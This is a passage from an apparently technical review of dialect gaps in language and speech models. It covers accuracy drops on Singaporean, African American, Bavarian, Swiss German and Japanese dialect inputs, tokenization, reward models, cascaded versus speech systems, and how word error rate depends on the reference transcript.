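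The models scored 29.4 points lower on the Singapore questions than on the Taiwan ones. People scored only 3.9 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. If the people taking each test knew the region it came from, harder questions can't explain most of the models' gap. The models also averaged lower on the Malaysia questions than on the mainland China ones, but so did people, and the gap between models and people was smaller for Malaysia.

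The best model also depends on the region. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored almost the same on the mainland questions (81.0 and 78.8 percent), but DeepSeek led by 19 points on the Hong Kong questions and GPT-5.1 led by 15 on the Singapore ones. The mainland scores would have been very little help to a buyer in either city choosing between the two models.

Part of the gap between Taiwan and Singapore comes from how the questions were built. The number of correct replies per question differs between regions, which affects a score that requires a model to pick the exact set. After Zheng and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 29.4 to 19.1 points. The mix of topics also differs, since Singapore has 96 questions about food, more than twice as many as any other region.

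To estimate how many errors came from language, Zheng and colleagues had three language models classify the mistakes made by three of the tested models, deciding each case by majority vote. Misunderstood words and phrases accounted for 52 to 67 percent of the mistakes, missing knowledge of local institutions and customs for 18 to 31 percent, and other causes for the rest. The classification agreed with human judgments in 84 of 100 cases. The results suggest that vocabulary is the larger problem, but the two categories overlap, because knowing what *karung guni* means is also knowing something about Singapore.

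Explaining the local expression in the standard language and asking the question again would separate the two more directly. If a model fails on "the *karung guni* man is here" but succeeds when the sentence says that a man collecting old appliances is here, it lacked the word, whereas a model that fails both times lacks something else. Zheng and colleagues already have standard Chinese versions of their questions, made to compare how models represent the two kinds of text internally. Scoring models on both versions would allow a direct comparison for each question.

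The reply is equally useless to the user in Singapore whether the model lacks the word or the local knowledge, but the difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix. If a model can interpret an expression but fails to identify the speaker's region, naming the region might be enough. Zheng and colleagues tested this by telling five models to act as experts on the region's language and culture. The models' scores on the Singapore questions rose by an average of 3.8 points but remained about 39 points below people's.

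## Why the same question in dialect gets a worse answer

Missing vocabulary explains some failures, such as when a model has never learned the phrase *karung guni*, but not all of them. The AAE version of a ReDial problem uses mostly ordinary English words, and models still solve it less often. To produce an answer, software splits the question into pieces of text, and the model uses what it learned in training to calculate which pieces are likely to come next. Researchers can look for the step that causes the gap by changing a question's wording while keeping its meaning.

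### One grammatical rule at a time

Pan and colleagues tested single grammatical rules as well as whole dialects. They took about 35,000 questions from MMLU, SciQ (science exams) and BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google). They used Multi-VALUE to apply one rule at a time to every question that allowed it, and left the answer options unchanged. Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini then answered both versions of each question.

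About 20 dialect rules significantly lowered accuracy. The table shows the three that the study examines most closely, all of which AAE shares with other dialects. GPT-4o mini answered the standard version of each question in the table correctly and the dialect version wrongly.

| Rule | Standard question | Changed question | Change in points where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It* in place of *there* | How many kcal are there in one gram of ethanol? | How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol? | −3.1 |
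| *Y'all* in place of *you* | Can you drive with a beer in Texas? | Can y'all drive with a beer in Texas? | −1.3 |
| No *is* or *are* before a noun | Alpha emission is a type of what? | Alpha emission a type of what? | −1.0 |

Some of these losses may come from unnatural text. The eWAVE atlas lists *y'all* as a plural form, but in the Texas question *you* means people in general.

A rule's total effect also depends on how often it applies. Replacing *there* with *it* changed only 1,629 questions, so each model lost about 51 correct answers on average. Leaving out prepositions, as in Singaporean English, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points but changed 28,036 questions, so each model lost about 342.

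Pan and colleagues report that dialect lowers accuracy by up to 20 percent and that a few grammar rules explain most of the loss. Both results come from questions that each model had answered correctly in Standard American English. On the full tests, which also count questions a model got right only in dialect, the largest drop was 5.6 points, for Mistral 7B on yes/no questions in Singaporean English.

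On the selected questions, each of the three rules accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss from applying all of a dialect's rules. In AAE, Appalachian and Southern English, the share was 64 to 85 percent. The study's results for Singaporean English show why these shares are too high. Those results cover questions to which three rules apply, including a rule that ends a relative clause with the word *one*.

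| Rules applied | Change in points, all questions | Change in points, questions answered correctly in SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No prepositions | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| No *is* or *are* | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| *One* after a relative clause | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| All three | −2.0 | −5.8 |

On the selected questions, the three rules individually account for 48, 51 and 44 percent of the combined loss, a total of 143 percent. The total exceeds 100 because any rewording can make a shaky answer wrong, and different rules often affect the same answers. On all questions, the shares are about 25, 17 and 19 percent, and the remaining 40 percent or so appears only when the rules occur together. Some rules clearly cause more of the loss than others, but much of it comes from several small changes in one sentence. In a regression from the same study, 12 of 13 categories of rules significantly lowered the odds of a correct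 answer, which also suggests that the loss has many sources.

### Splitting text into pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, or *tokens*, from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common spellings end up as one token, while rare ones stay in several. *Building* might be a single token, while *buildin'* becomes *build*, *in* and an apostrophe. The model then has to interpret a combination that was less common in its training data.

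In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang ran seven tokenizers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on tweets in African American English (AAE) and on rewrites of them in Standard American English (SAE). The AAE versions needed an average of 7 more tokens per 100 words. In sentences generated by Multi-VALUE, AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than SAE, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. A likely reason is that Multi-VALUE's rules for those two dialects delete articles and other short words, which leaves less text to split.

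In Pan and colleagues' tests, models usually did worse on Indian and Singaporean English than on AAE. If extra tokens were the main cause of worse answers, we would expect the opposite.

Comparisons between languages are also weak evidence that splitting words into more tokens causes lower accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models and five subjects, and more tokens went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations. But languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so the lack of text could explain both. The relationship also depends on the task. In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) found that more tokens went with worse results when a model had to find an answer in a passage. When it had to identify a dialect, more tokens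 went with better results in two of three models, perhaps because small pieces preserve spelling details that distinguish dialects.

### Spelling out every letter

Yang tested the effect of splitting more directly by having nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answer the ReDial problems twice, once with normal tokens and once with every character as its own token. With character tokens, the model receives both *buildin'* and *building* letter by letter, so a gap caused by uneven splitting should shrink. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. With only nine models, the test could have missed a modest effect. If only the direction of each change is counted, at least eight of the nine models would have had to agree for a significant result.

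The swap also disturbs the model in other ways, because its training never included text split like this. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models process such text as if it contained misspellings. Across 20 tests, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0 percent. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 68.2 to 44.2. Drops this large could hide a change of a point or two in the dialect gap.

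The swap also can't undo the effects of training. If normal splitting made AAE spellings harder to learn, the model's parameters would already reflect that, and spelling out the question wouldn't change them. Yang's test therefore counts against splitting when the model answers as the main cause, but not against splitting during training.

To study the effect during training, researchers have to train models with different tokenizers. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, did this with small BERT models, all trained on the same kinds of text. They tested the models on four GLUE tasks in standard English, then on versions of those tasks with added typos and dialect versions generated by Multi-VALUE. The first three tokenizers in the table differ in the text used to build their list of tokens, and the last two differ in the length of the list.

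| Tokenizer | Standard | Typos | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Wikipedia | 80.7 | 68.3 | 79.3 |
| Built on Twitter | 81.1 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| Built on biomedical abstracts | 80.8 | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 500 tokens | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |

Building the token list from Twitter instead of biomedical abstracts barely changed the dialect score, even though Twitter contains far more informal spelling. A list of 500 tokens, which splits most words into very small pieces, helped with typos but lowered the dialect and standard scores by about the same amount.

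A better tokenizer alone may therefore not close the gap. It could give *buildin'* its own token, but the model would still have to learn from its training text what that token means and how people use it. A better tokenizer would help even less with grammar. "Alpha emission a type of what?" contains the same words as the standard question except *is*, so there is no unusual spelling to split. But Multi-VALUE mainly changes grammar, so Wegmann and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about dialects such as Bavarian, where spelling differs more.

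### Prediction loss

During its initial training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss for each token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss for a text is the average over its tokens. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 25 percent gives 1.39.

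Yang measured loss on the ReDial problems in nine models that had completed only this initial training. Loss was 0.47 to 0.66 nats higher for AAE than for SAE, depending on the model, with an average difference of 0.56. A rise of 0.56 nats means the probability a model assigns to the actual next token typically falls by 43 percent, for example from 50 percent to about 29 percent.

*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a difference in loss becomes a ratio of perplexities. The next table combines Yang's measurements on sentences from Multi-VALUE with the average change in accuracy that Pan and colleagues found on yes/no questions across their three models.

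| Dialect | Tokens compared with SAE | Perplexity divided by SAE perplexity | Change in accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | more | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Appalachian English | more | 2.1 | −1.3 |
| AAE | more | 3.1 | −2.7 |
| Indian English | fewer | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| Singaporean English | fewer | 4.9 | −4.5 |

Accuracy falls steadily as perplexity rises, but the number of tokens doesn't predict it. The link with perplexity doesn't show that poor prediction causes wrong answers, because the software rewrites questions more heavily for some dialects than for others. It changed 39 percent of the yes/no questions for Chicano English and nearly all of them for Singaporean English. Heavier rewriting makes the text less predictable and is also more likely to damage the question.

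Unpredictability alone can't explain the loss in accuracy, because random typing errors can make text even less predictable than dialect does, yet lower accuracy less. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in the standard ReDial problems roughly doubled their perplexity, while the AAE wording raised it by about 65 percent. But Yang reports that AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while none of the typing errors or translations into other languages lowered it by more than 1.2.

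The small loss from deleting characters is surprising, because random deletion also removes digits from numbers, and another team should check this result. But it fits Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that two of three models did worse on AAE questions than on standard questions that contained errors and were equally unpredictable.

### Training gradients

During training, a model predicts a text, then adjusts its parameters slightly to lower its loss on that text. The *gradient* gives the direction and relative size of the adjustments. If two texts have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in similar ways. Yang compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

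Yang found that gradients were less similar between the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem than between unrelated SAE problems, with average similarities of 0.35 and 0.57 respectively. Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because the direction of a gradient shows what a model would learn from a text, not how difficult the learning would be. Gradients also evidently depend heavily on a text's form. Unrelated SAE problems share standard spelling and grammar, which probably makes their gradients more alike. Altering the letters of an SAE problem also lowered the similarity to its original, to 0.36 with 15 percent of the characters deleted and 0.29 with alternating capitals.

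The gradient differences also did not predict which problems the models got wrong. Gradient similarity averaged 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both varieties and 0.354 for the rest. The differences mean that a model would learn differently from the two varieties, but no evidence yet links them to worse answers.

### Reward models

After initial training, developers usually train a model to give answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, on examples of people's preferences and use its scores instead. If the reward model handles African American English (AAE) badly, the model trained on its scores could too.

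Yang paired the same correct answer with the SAE and AAE versions of each ReDial problem and had ten reward models score each pairing. Five models gave significantly higher scores when the problem was in SAE, three when it was in AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Scores were higher in SAE for programming problems and higher in AAE for logic and planning problems. Within each subject, the average difference was at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

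Even a consistent difference of this kind might do little harm, because developers mainly use reward scores to compare answers to the same question. Lowering the scores of all answers to an AAE question by the same amount doesn't change which one scores highest.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. But these words have different meanings, so the result is weak evidence about dialect.

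*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then repeated the test after using software to rewrite the questions and answers in African American English (AAE). The models chose the better answer about 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a number, but it scored the number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

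Mistakes like these could teach an assistant to give worse answers in AAE, but tests that use generated text may exaggerate them. Mire and colleagues compared scores for whole texts and found that all 17 models scored SAE higher than AAE generated by software. When people wrote the AAE, nine models scored it significantly higher than SAE, and only six scored SAE higher. Neither study trained an assistant with the reward models it tested, so how these models affect the answers users receive is unknown.

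### Evidence about causes

Researchers have shown that changing the wording of a question causes worse answers by rewording questions and comparing the results. Pan and colleagues did this for individual dialect rules, and the ReDial comparison does it for AAE as a whole, although its rewrites also changed the tone and introduced some errors. Loss, gradients and reward scores are known only to differ between varieties. Nobody has removed one of these differences and checked whether the accuracy gap closes. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't show when in training the gap arises.

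A plausible common cause is that training texts contain little dialect. A model that has seen few sentences like "How many kcal is it" would predict them poorly and might also misunderstand them. One could test this directly by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of dialect and comparing their gaps. Some evidence suggests that the training text matters more than the splitting. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) reports continued training of a model on Standard German. Randomly altering letters raised the model's accuracy on dialect commands from 61.1 to 71.2 percent, while varying only the splitting raised it to 63.3 percent.

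A test written only in the standard variety can't detect any of these differences, because each is between two versions of a text. MMLU includes a question about how many kcal *are there* in a gram of ethanol, but not the dialect version with *is it*. If a developer revised the training text so that a model understood AAE better, its standard score might stay the same, and the developer would have no sign that the revision had worked.

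## Spoken dialect: why results on text do not predict results on speech

The tests described so far gave models written questions, although people speak their dialects far more often than they write them. Many dialect speakers also want speech technology more than text tools. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about which technologies they would find useful. The most popular was a voice assistant that understands dialect, which 71 percent of all respondents and 87 percent of the Swiss favored. Software that transcribes dialect speech into Standard German had 61 percent support, and a search engine that accepts dialect had 43 percent. Fewer than half wanted the assistant to answer in dialect. The researchers recruited people through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies,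 so the sample probably has too many enthusiasts. About a third of the respondents worked to preserve their dialect, but leaving them out barely changed the order of preferences.

Developers can build a voice assistant in two ways. A *cascaded system* uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn the recording into text, then gives that text to a text model. A *speech model* works on the audio directly. Its first part, the encoder, turns short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, and the rest of the model uses these to produce the answer. Most benchmarks skip speech and give a text model a written version of the request.

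Dialect affects these three setups differently. A text model has to process unfamiliar spellings. In a cascaded system, the speech recognizer may replace a dialect word with the wrong standard word, and the text model cannot check the recording. But the recognizer may also choose the right standard word, and this *normalization* gives the text model a sentence in the variety it handles best.

### German and Bavarian from the same speaker

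Blaschke and colleagues compared all three setups on commands to a digital assistant. The models had to sort each command into one of ten types, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They learned to do this from about 2,500 Standard German commands and no Bavarian ones. The text models received the commands in writing, and the speech models received them as recordings.

The main test used 412 commands from xSID in Standard German and Bavarian. The woman who translated them into Bavarian, a native speaker of both varieties, read both versions aloud under the same recording conditions, so a difference between the two scores can't come from a different voice or a noisier room. The table gives the average accuracy of four text models, nine speech models and 36 cascaded systems, each pairing one of nine speech recognizers with one of the four text models. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

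| Setup | Standard German | Bavarian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.8% | 58.8% | 23.0 |
| Cascaded | 77.1% | 52.5% | 24.6 |
| Speech | 70.6% | 60.8% | 9.8 |

On average, text models scored 11 points higher than speech models in Standard German but 2 points lower in Bavarian. The 2-point difference is only about eight commands, and the averages mix strong and weak models, but the reversal is larger between some individual models of similar size. The text model XLM-R large scored 85.9 percent in Standard German, compared with 76.1 percent for a version of the speech model XLS-R. In Bavarian, XLM-R large scored 59.0 percent and the same version of XLS-R scored 66.0 percent.

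XLM-R large had the best German score of any system, so a developer with only German results would choose it. The encoder of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper large-v3, working directly on the audio, scored 82.7 percent in German and 72.5 percent in Bavarian. Choosing XLM-R large over Whisper's encoder would give about 13 more correct answers on the German commands but about 56 fewer on the Bavarian ones. But Whisper's encoder is twice as large, so using audio may not be the only reason it did better in Bavarian.

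Results depend on training as well as the type of input. The text model mBERT was the only model in the study whose general training text included Bavarian. It scored 65.0 percent in Bavarian, better than six of the nine speech models. Speech models that had been trained to transcribe speech averaged 63.5 percent in Bavarian, compared with 55.4 percent for the others.

A voice assistant can use either a cascaded system or a speech model. Six of the speech models could also serve as recognizers in a cascaded system, so the two approaches can be compared directly. In Bavarian, all six did better when they worked directly on the audio, by 5.6 to 17.9 points on average. In German, the difference was 2 points or less for four of the six, so a test in German alone would suggest that the choice hardly matters.

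The cascaded systems were trained on clean text but had to classify transcripts with errors, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Blaschke and colleagues therefore trained six of them on automatic transcripts instead. The changes in their Bavarian scores ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 9.4, but the matching speech model still did better in five of the six cases.

Speech models may handle Bavarian better than text models do because it differs from German mainly in pronunciation. A text model may get little information from the pieces of an unfamiliar spelling such as *Wegga*, whereas a speech encoder tends to represent similar sounds with similar numbers. Blaschke and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

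The gap between German and Bavarian also depends on where the test commands come from. On a second set of commands, from the same collection as the training data, text models averaged 93.1 percent in German and 59.7 percent in written Bavarian. Their Bavarian score was almost the same as on xSID, but their German score was 11 points higher, probably because the commands resembled those they had trained on. A standard-language test that resembles a model's training data can therefore overstate its quality for dialect speakers even more.

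All the xSID recordings come from one woman in her twenties reading prepared sentences, which lack the hesitations and corrections of spontaneous commands. She speaks the Bavarian of rural Upper Bavaria, and the models may perform better or worse on other Bavarian speakers. The models are small and only choose from a list of ten requests, so the scores don't show how well a current assistant would answer a spoken question. Blaschke and colleagues left out larger models because they could not control what those models had learned about such tasks.

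### When a transcript helps and when it hurts

None of the recognizers supports Bavarian, so Blaschke and colleagues set them all to write German. For "Zoag ma olle Erinnerungen" ("Show me all reminders"), Whisper large-v3 wrote *Zeug mir alle Erinnerungen*. It correctly normalized *ma* to *mir* and *olle* to *alle*, but wrote a verb that means "beget" instead of "show". It got the word for reminders right, so a text model could still guess what the user wanted. For "Zoag alle Wegga" ("Show all alarms"), Whisper wrote *Zwerg-Olewecke*, which is "dwarf" followed by a nonsense word.

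An annotator checked Whisper large-v3's transcripts of 125 commands in each variety. The last row of the table shows how often cascaded systems using Whisper identified the request in the same commands.

| Result | German speech | Bavarian speech |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript is fluent German | 98.4% | 29.6% |
| Transcript keeps the meaning | 84.0% | 20.0% |
| Transcript has keywords for the request | 97.6% | 56.8% |
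| System identifies the request | 80.3% | 59.9% |

For German speech, the systems identified the type of request about as often as the transcript kept the request's meaning, but for Bavarian they identified it three times as often as the meaning survived. A few surviving keywords are enough to identify the type of request, but not to carry it out. When the speaker asked in Bavarian for a reminder at four that afternoon, Whisper wrote the German for "set reminder for" and then two nonsense words. A system could get full credit for identifying this as a reminder request even though the transcript doesn't include the time. The Bavarian score of about 60 percent overstates how many commands an assistant could complete.

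Transcription worked much better for Swiss German. In a supporting experiment, Blaschke and colleagues trained text models to sort Standard German sentences into ten topics, then tested them on 396 new sentences, each in Standard German and eight Swiss German dialects. The models averaged 54.0 percent on written Standard German and 43.7 percent on written Swiss German. On Whisper large-v3's transcripts of spoken Swiss German, they scored 52.7 percent, almost as high as on written Standard German. On transcripts from the worst recognizer, a version of XLS-R, they scored only 32.1 percent.

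The recognizer XLS-R writes letters for the sounds it detects, whether or not they form likely words. Whisper also predicts likely word sequences, so it tends to turn dialect into ordinary German. Its Swiss German transcripts matched the German originals much more closely than its Bavarian transcripts did, partly because the Bavarian and German commands were translated separately from English. The dataset has no recordings of the Standard German sentences, so the experiment could not compare speech models with the other two setups.

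These results also show that a text model's score on written dialect can either overstate or understate how well it will serve someone who speaks that dialect. Compared with the written dialect, transcripts from Whisper large-v3 raised the text models' average score by 2.6 points for Bavarian and 8.9 for Swiss German, while transcripts from weaker recognizers lowered it. In German, transcription only introduced errors, and none of the cascaded systems matched its text model's score on the written commands.

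### Larger speech models

In *PolySpeech-100*, Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested larger systems on reading comprehension items read aloud. Each item has a passage, a question and four possible answers. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 22 systems. Qwen2.5-Omni and the Qwen2.5 text model belong to the same family and are about the same size.

| System | Ten major languages | 19 Chinese dialects |
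|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, from audio | 94.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, from audio | 84.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-Audio-mini, from audio | 83.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5, from Whisper transcripts | 83.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5, from Qwen3-ASR transcripts | 81.8% | 72.4% |

Apart from Gemini, these systems scored within about 3 points of each other on the major languages but differed by up to 23 points on the Chinese dialects. GPT-Audio-mini did worse on the dialects than either cascaded system, even though it works from audio.

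The difference between the columns is not a dialect gap, because the major languages include English and others besides Mandarin. That difference can also hide large gaps for individual dialects. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 87.4 percent in Standard Mandarin but 66.4 percent in the speech of Shanghai.

Yang and colleagues argue that speech models do better on Chinese dialects than cascaded systems, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model, because transcription discards intonation and stress. Transcription errors seem to explain more of the difference. Replacing Whisper with Qwen3-ASR, while keeping the same text model, reduced the cascaded system's deficit from 16 points to 6, even though Qwen3-ASR's output was still plain text. The questions also had a neutral tone, so intonation had less chance to affect the answer.

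The dialect speech is synthetic. A language model rewrote the text in dialect, and a speech generator read it aloud. Yang and colleagues then checked the recordings with recognizers, including Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, and regenerated or removed those whose transcripts contained too many errors. This filter probably also removed some good dialect speech that the recognizers could not handle, in which case the test would underestimate how much worse cascaded systems do on real dialect. The models' scores on synthetic speech correlated at 0.83 with their scores on human recordings, but a strong correlation doesn't show that the gaps are the same size.

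A speech model can also work internally much like a cascaded system. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascaded systems built on the same text model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascaded counterpart, but Qwen2-Audio did not. With background noise, cascaded systems did better. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) deliberately makes a speech model work more like a cascaded system by having it write a sentence in the standard language before translating it into English. The fact that a product accepts audio directly is therefore not enough to predict how it will handle dialect.

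### Japanese speech models and the text models inside them

The Munich study compared text and speech models with different training histories, but Mizumoto and colleagues built each speech model from one of the text models they tested. They took four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and connected each to Whisper's encoder through an adapter, a small component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In the main comparison, they trained the adapter on about 3 million recordings and left the encoder and language model unchanged.

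The models translated sentences in 20 Japanese dialects into English. Speakers from each region recorded the sentences by reading standard Japanese text aloud in their own dialect. The dialects are in two groups, each with its own set of sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for the first group. BLEU compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

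| Language model | Standard text | Dialect text | Standard speech | Dialect speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow | 32.2 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| Sarashina | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 20.9 |
| LLM-jp | 30.1 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 20.6 |

LLM-jp beat Llama on text in both standard Japanese and dialect, but did much worse on speech in both. A developer choosing between them by text scores would pick the wrong one for a spoken service, even in standard Japanese.

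The share of its standard score that a model kept in dialect was more predictable, with a correlation of 0.85 between text and speech across models and dialects. This is partly because some dialects, such as Tsugaru and Akita in northern Japan, were hard in both forms. A text test can therefore indicate which dialects will be difficult in speech, but not which model will translate them best. The ratio also has the weakness described earlier. LLM-jp kept the largest share of its standard score in speech, 78 percent, but gave the worst translations of dialect speech.

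Unlike in the Munich study, speech usually made the relative loss larger. Swallow's score fell by 16 percent from standard to dialect text and by 23 percent from standard to dialect speech. The task may explain part of this, since translation requires understanding the whole sentence, while sorting commands may require only a keyword. The recordings could also have widened the gap for a reason unrelated to dialect. People had recorded only the dialect versions, so Mizumoto and colleagues used a synthetic voice for standard Japanese, and its clear, regular speech may have been easier to understand than the human recordings.

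The reference translations also add uncertainty because GPT-4o produced them from the standard sentences. A translation of the dialect version may lose points for wording that differs from GPT-4o's. Swallow's losses were smaller, at 4 percent in text and 7 percent in speech, when measured with BLEURT, which is designed to compare meaning instead of exact wording.

Training on dialect speech reduced most dialects' losses relative to standard Japanese. Mizumoto and colleagues added about 2,500 recorded sentences from one group of dialects to the training data and tested the models on the other group. Scores for standard Japanese changed by up to about 2 points in either direction but tended to rise, so worse standard translations don't explain the improvement. Adjusting Whisper's encoder as well helped further, especially for Tsugaru and other dialects that had started with the largest losses.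 Much of the difficulty therefore lies in how the encoder represents dialect speech, which a text-only test of the language model cannot detect.

### Accent without dialect

An accent affects only pronunciation, whereas the Bavarian recordings in xSID also differ from the German ones in words and grammar. To separate these effects, the same speaker could record the Standard German commands with a Bavarian accent. The difference in performance between the two German recordings would show the effect of accent, and the remaining loss on Bavarian would come from its words and grammar. Blaschke and colleagues did not make such a recording, but other tests have used different voices for the same words.

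For *SD-QA* (Faisal, Keshava and colleagues, 2021), 255 speakers of 24 regional varieties of Arabic, Bengali, English, Korean and Swahili read existing written questions aloud. Google's speech recognizer transcribed the questions, and a text model then looked for the passage containing the answer. Because everyone within a language read from the same set of questions, the wording doesn't explain differences between regions.

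The system scored 53.4 out of 100 on the written English questions. On spoken English questions, with speech recognizers intended for each region, it scored between 48.8 for Indian English and 54.2 for New Zealand English. In Swahili, the score fell from 69.2 for written questions to 57.5 for Kenyan speakers and 56.3 for Tanzanian speakers. Most of the loss in Swahili therefore came from the switch to speech, which a text test would have missed, and little came from the difference between the two regions.

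In the Arabic test, speakers from seven countries read aloud questions written in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The system scored 65.0 on the written questions and between 63.0 and 65.6 on the spoken ones, depending on the speakers' country, with Morocco the highest. *PolySpeech-100* includes questions in Moroccan Arabic, and there the speech model Fun-Audio-Chat scored 69.7 percent in MSA and 45.1 percent in Moroccan. The systems and tasks differ, so the two results don't isolate the effect of dialect words, but the score for Moroccans reading MSA can't be used as a measure of performance on Moroccan Arabic.

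Faisal and colleagues also warn that where people live is an imperfect guide to their accent, and that reading aloud differs from spontaneous speech. Age could affect some comparisons too, because all the Kenyan English and Jordanian Arabic speakers were between 18 and 30.

Accent can have fairly little effect on how well newer speech models answer multiple-choice questions. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a version of the speech model Voxtral scored between 78.8 and 80.5 percent on English questions in six American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its scores by 1.0 to 5.3 points, so the order often mattered more than the accent. The similar scores across accents don't show that Voxtral would understand Indian English words or grammar equally well.

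Accent may affect the advice a model writes more than its choice of an answer, though the evidence for an accent effect is mixed. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) gave three speech models the same words in six English accents and had a language model rate the replies. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness ratings differed by 0.59 points between Southern British and Eastern European accents, while the largest difference for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. Politeness hardly varied, with 88 percent of comparisons ending in a tie. When the same language model picked the best and worst replies instead of scoring them, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

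## Scoring transcripts when a dialect has no standard spelling

Developers usually choose a speech recognizer by its *word error rate* (WER), which compares an automatic transcript with a reference transcript written by a person. Software aligns the two texts and counts the words that the recognizer replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

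WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower rate is better. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a recognizer can add any number of words. The formula assumes that each word has one correct spelling, which is roughly true of Standard German but not of Swiss German.

### One recording, two references

Blaschke and colleagues print part of a sentence about satellites, "Because many services that we use today", in Standard German and in the dialect of Bern.

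| Variety | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | Denn | viele | Dienste | die | wir | heute | nutzen |
| Bernese | Denn | vili | Dienschtä | wo | mer | hüt | nutzä |

Suppose a Bernese speaker says this and a recognizer outputs exactly the second row. Its WER is zero against a Bernese reference. Against the Standard German reference, six of the seven words count as wrong, so its WER is 86 percent even though it recognized every word correctly. A recognizer that output the first row would get the opposite results.

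The same thing happens with real recognizers. The table gives the WER of three of them on Swiss German recordings, scored first against Standard German references and then against references in the speaker's dialect.

| Recognizer | Standard German reference | Dialect reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 24.1% | 75.0% |
| Whisper base | 64.9% | 86.0% |
| XLS-R 300M | 83.0% | 82.7% |

Whisper large-v3 scores three times as badly against dialect references as against Standard German ones, although its transcripts are the same. The choice of reference can also change which recognizer scores better. Whisper base beats XLS-R by 18 points with Standard German references but loses to it by 3 points with dialect ones.

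Scoring against a Standard German reference measures how well a system translates dialect speech into the standard, which is what people reading subtitles need. Scoring against a dialect reference measures how faithfully the system writes down what the speaker said, which matters to a linguist or to someone dictating a message in dialect. A published error rate means little unless the publisher states which reference it used.

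*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) provides a dialect reference and a Standard German reference for the same recordings. On average, the two differ in 57 percent of their words, so a perfect dialect transcript would have a word error rate of roughly 57 percent against the Standard German reference. Vocabulary, word order and other grammar account for only a small part of the differences. Most of them probably come from spelling words as the speaker pronounces them.

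### Matching a test's writing habits

A dialect recording can have several correct transcripts even when it is transcribed into Standard German. Where a Swiss German speaker uses the equivalent of *hat gemacht* ("has done"), the reference may have *machte* ("did"). If a recognizer outputs *im Norden von Frankreich* ("in the north of France") and the reference is *im Norden Frankreichs*, one word counts as replaced and one as added. Two errors against a three-word reference give a WER of 67 percent, although both phrases mean the same thing.

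In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) tried to measure how much of the error rate comes from such differences. Akeret fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 1,367 hours of Swiss German, mostly television programs with Standard German subtitles. On a public test of 5,750 recordings, the model's word error rate fell from 28.6 to 25.6 percent. Akeret then wrote a program to sort the transcripts into categories.

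| Category | Transcripts | Contribution to WER in points |
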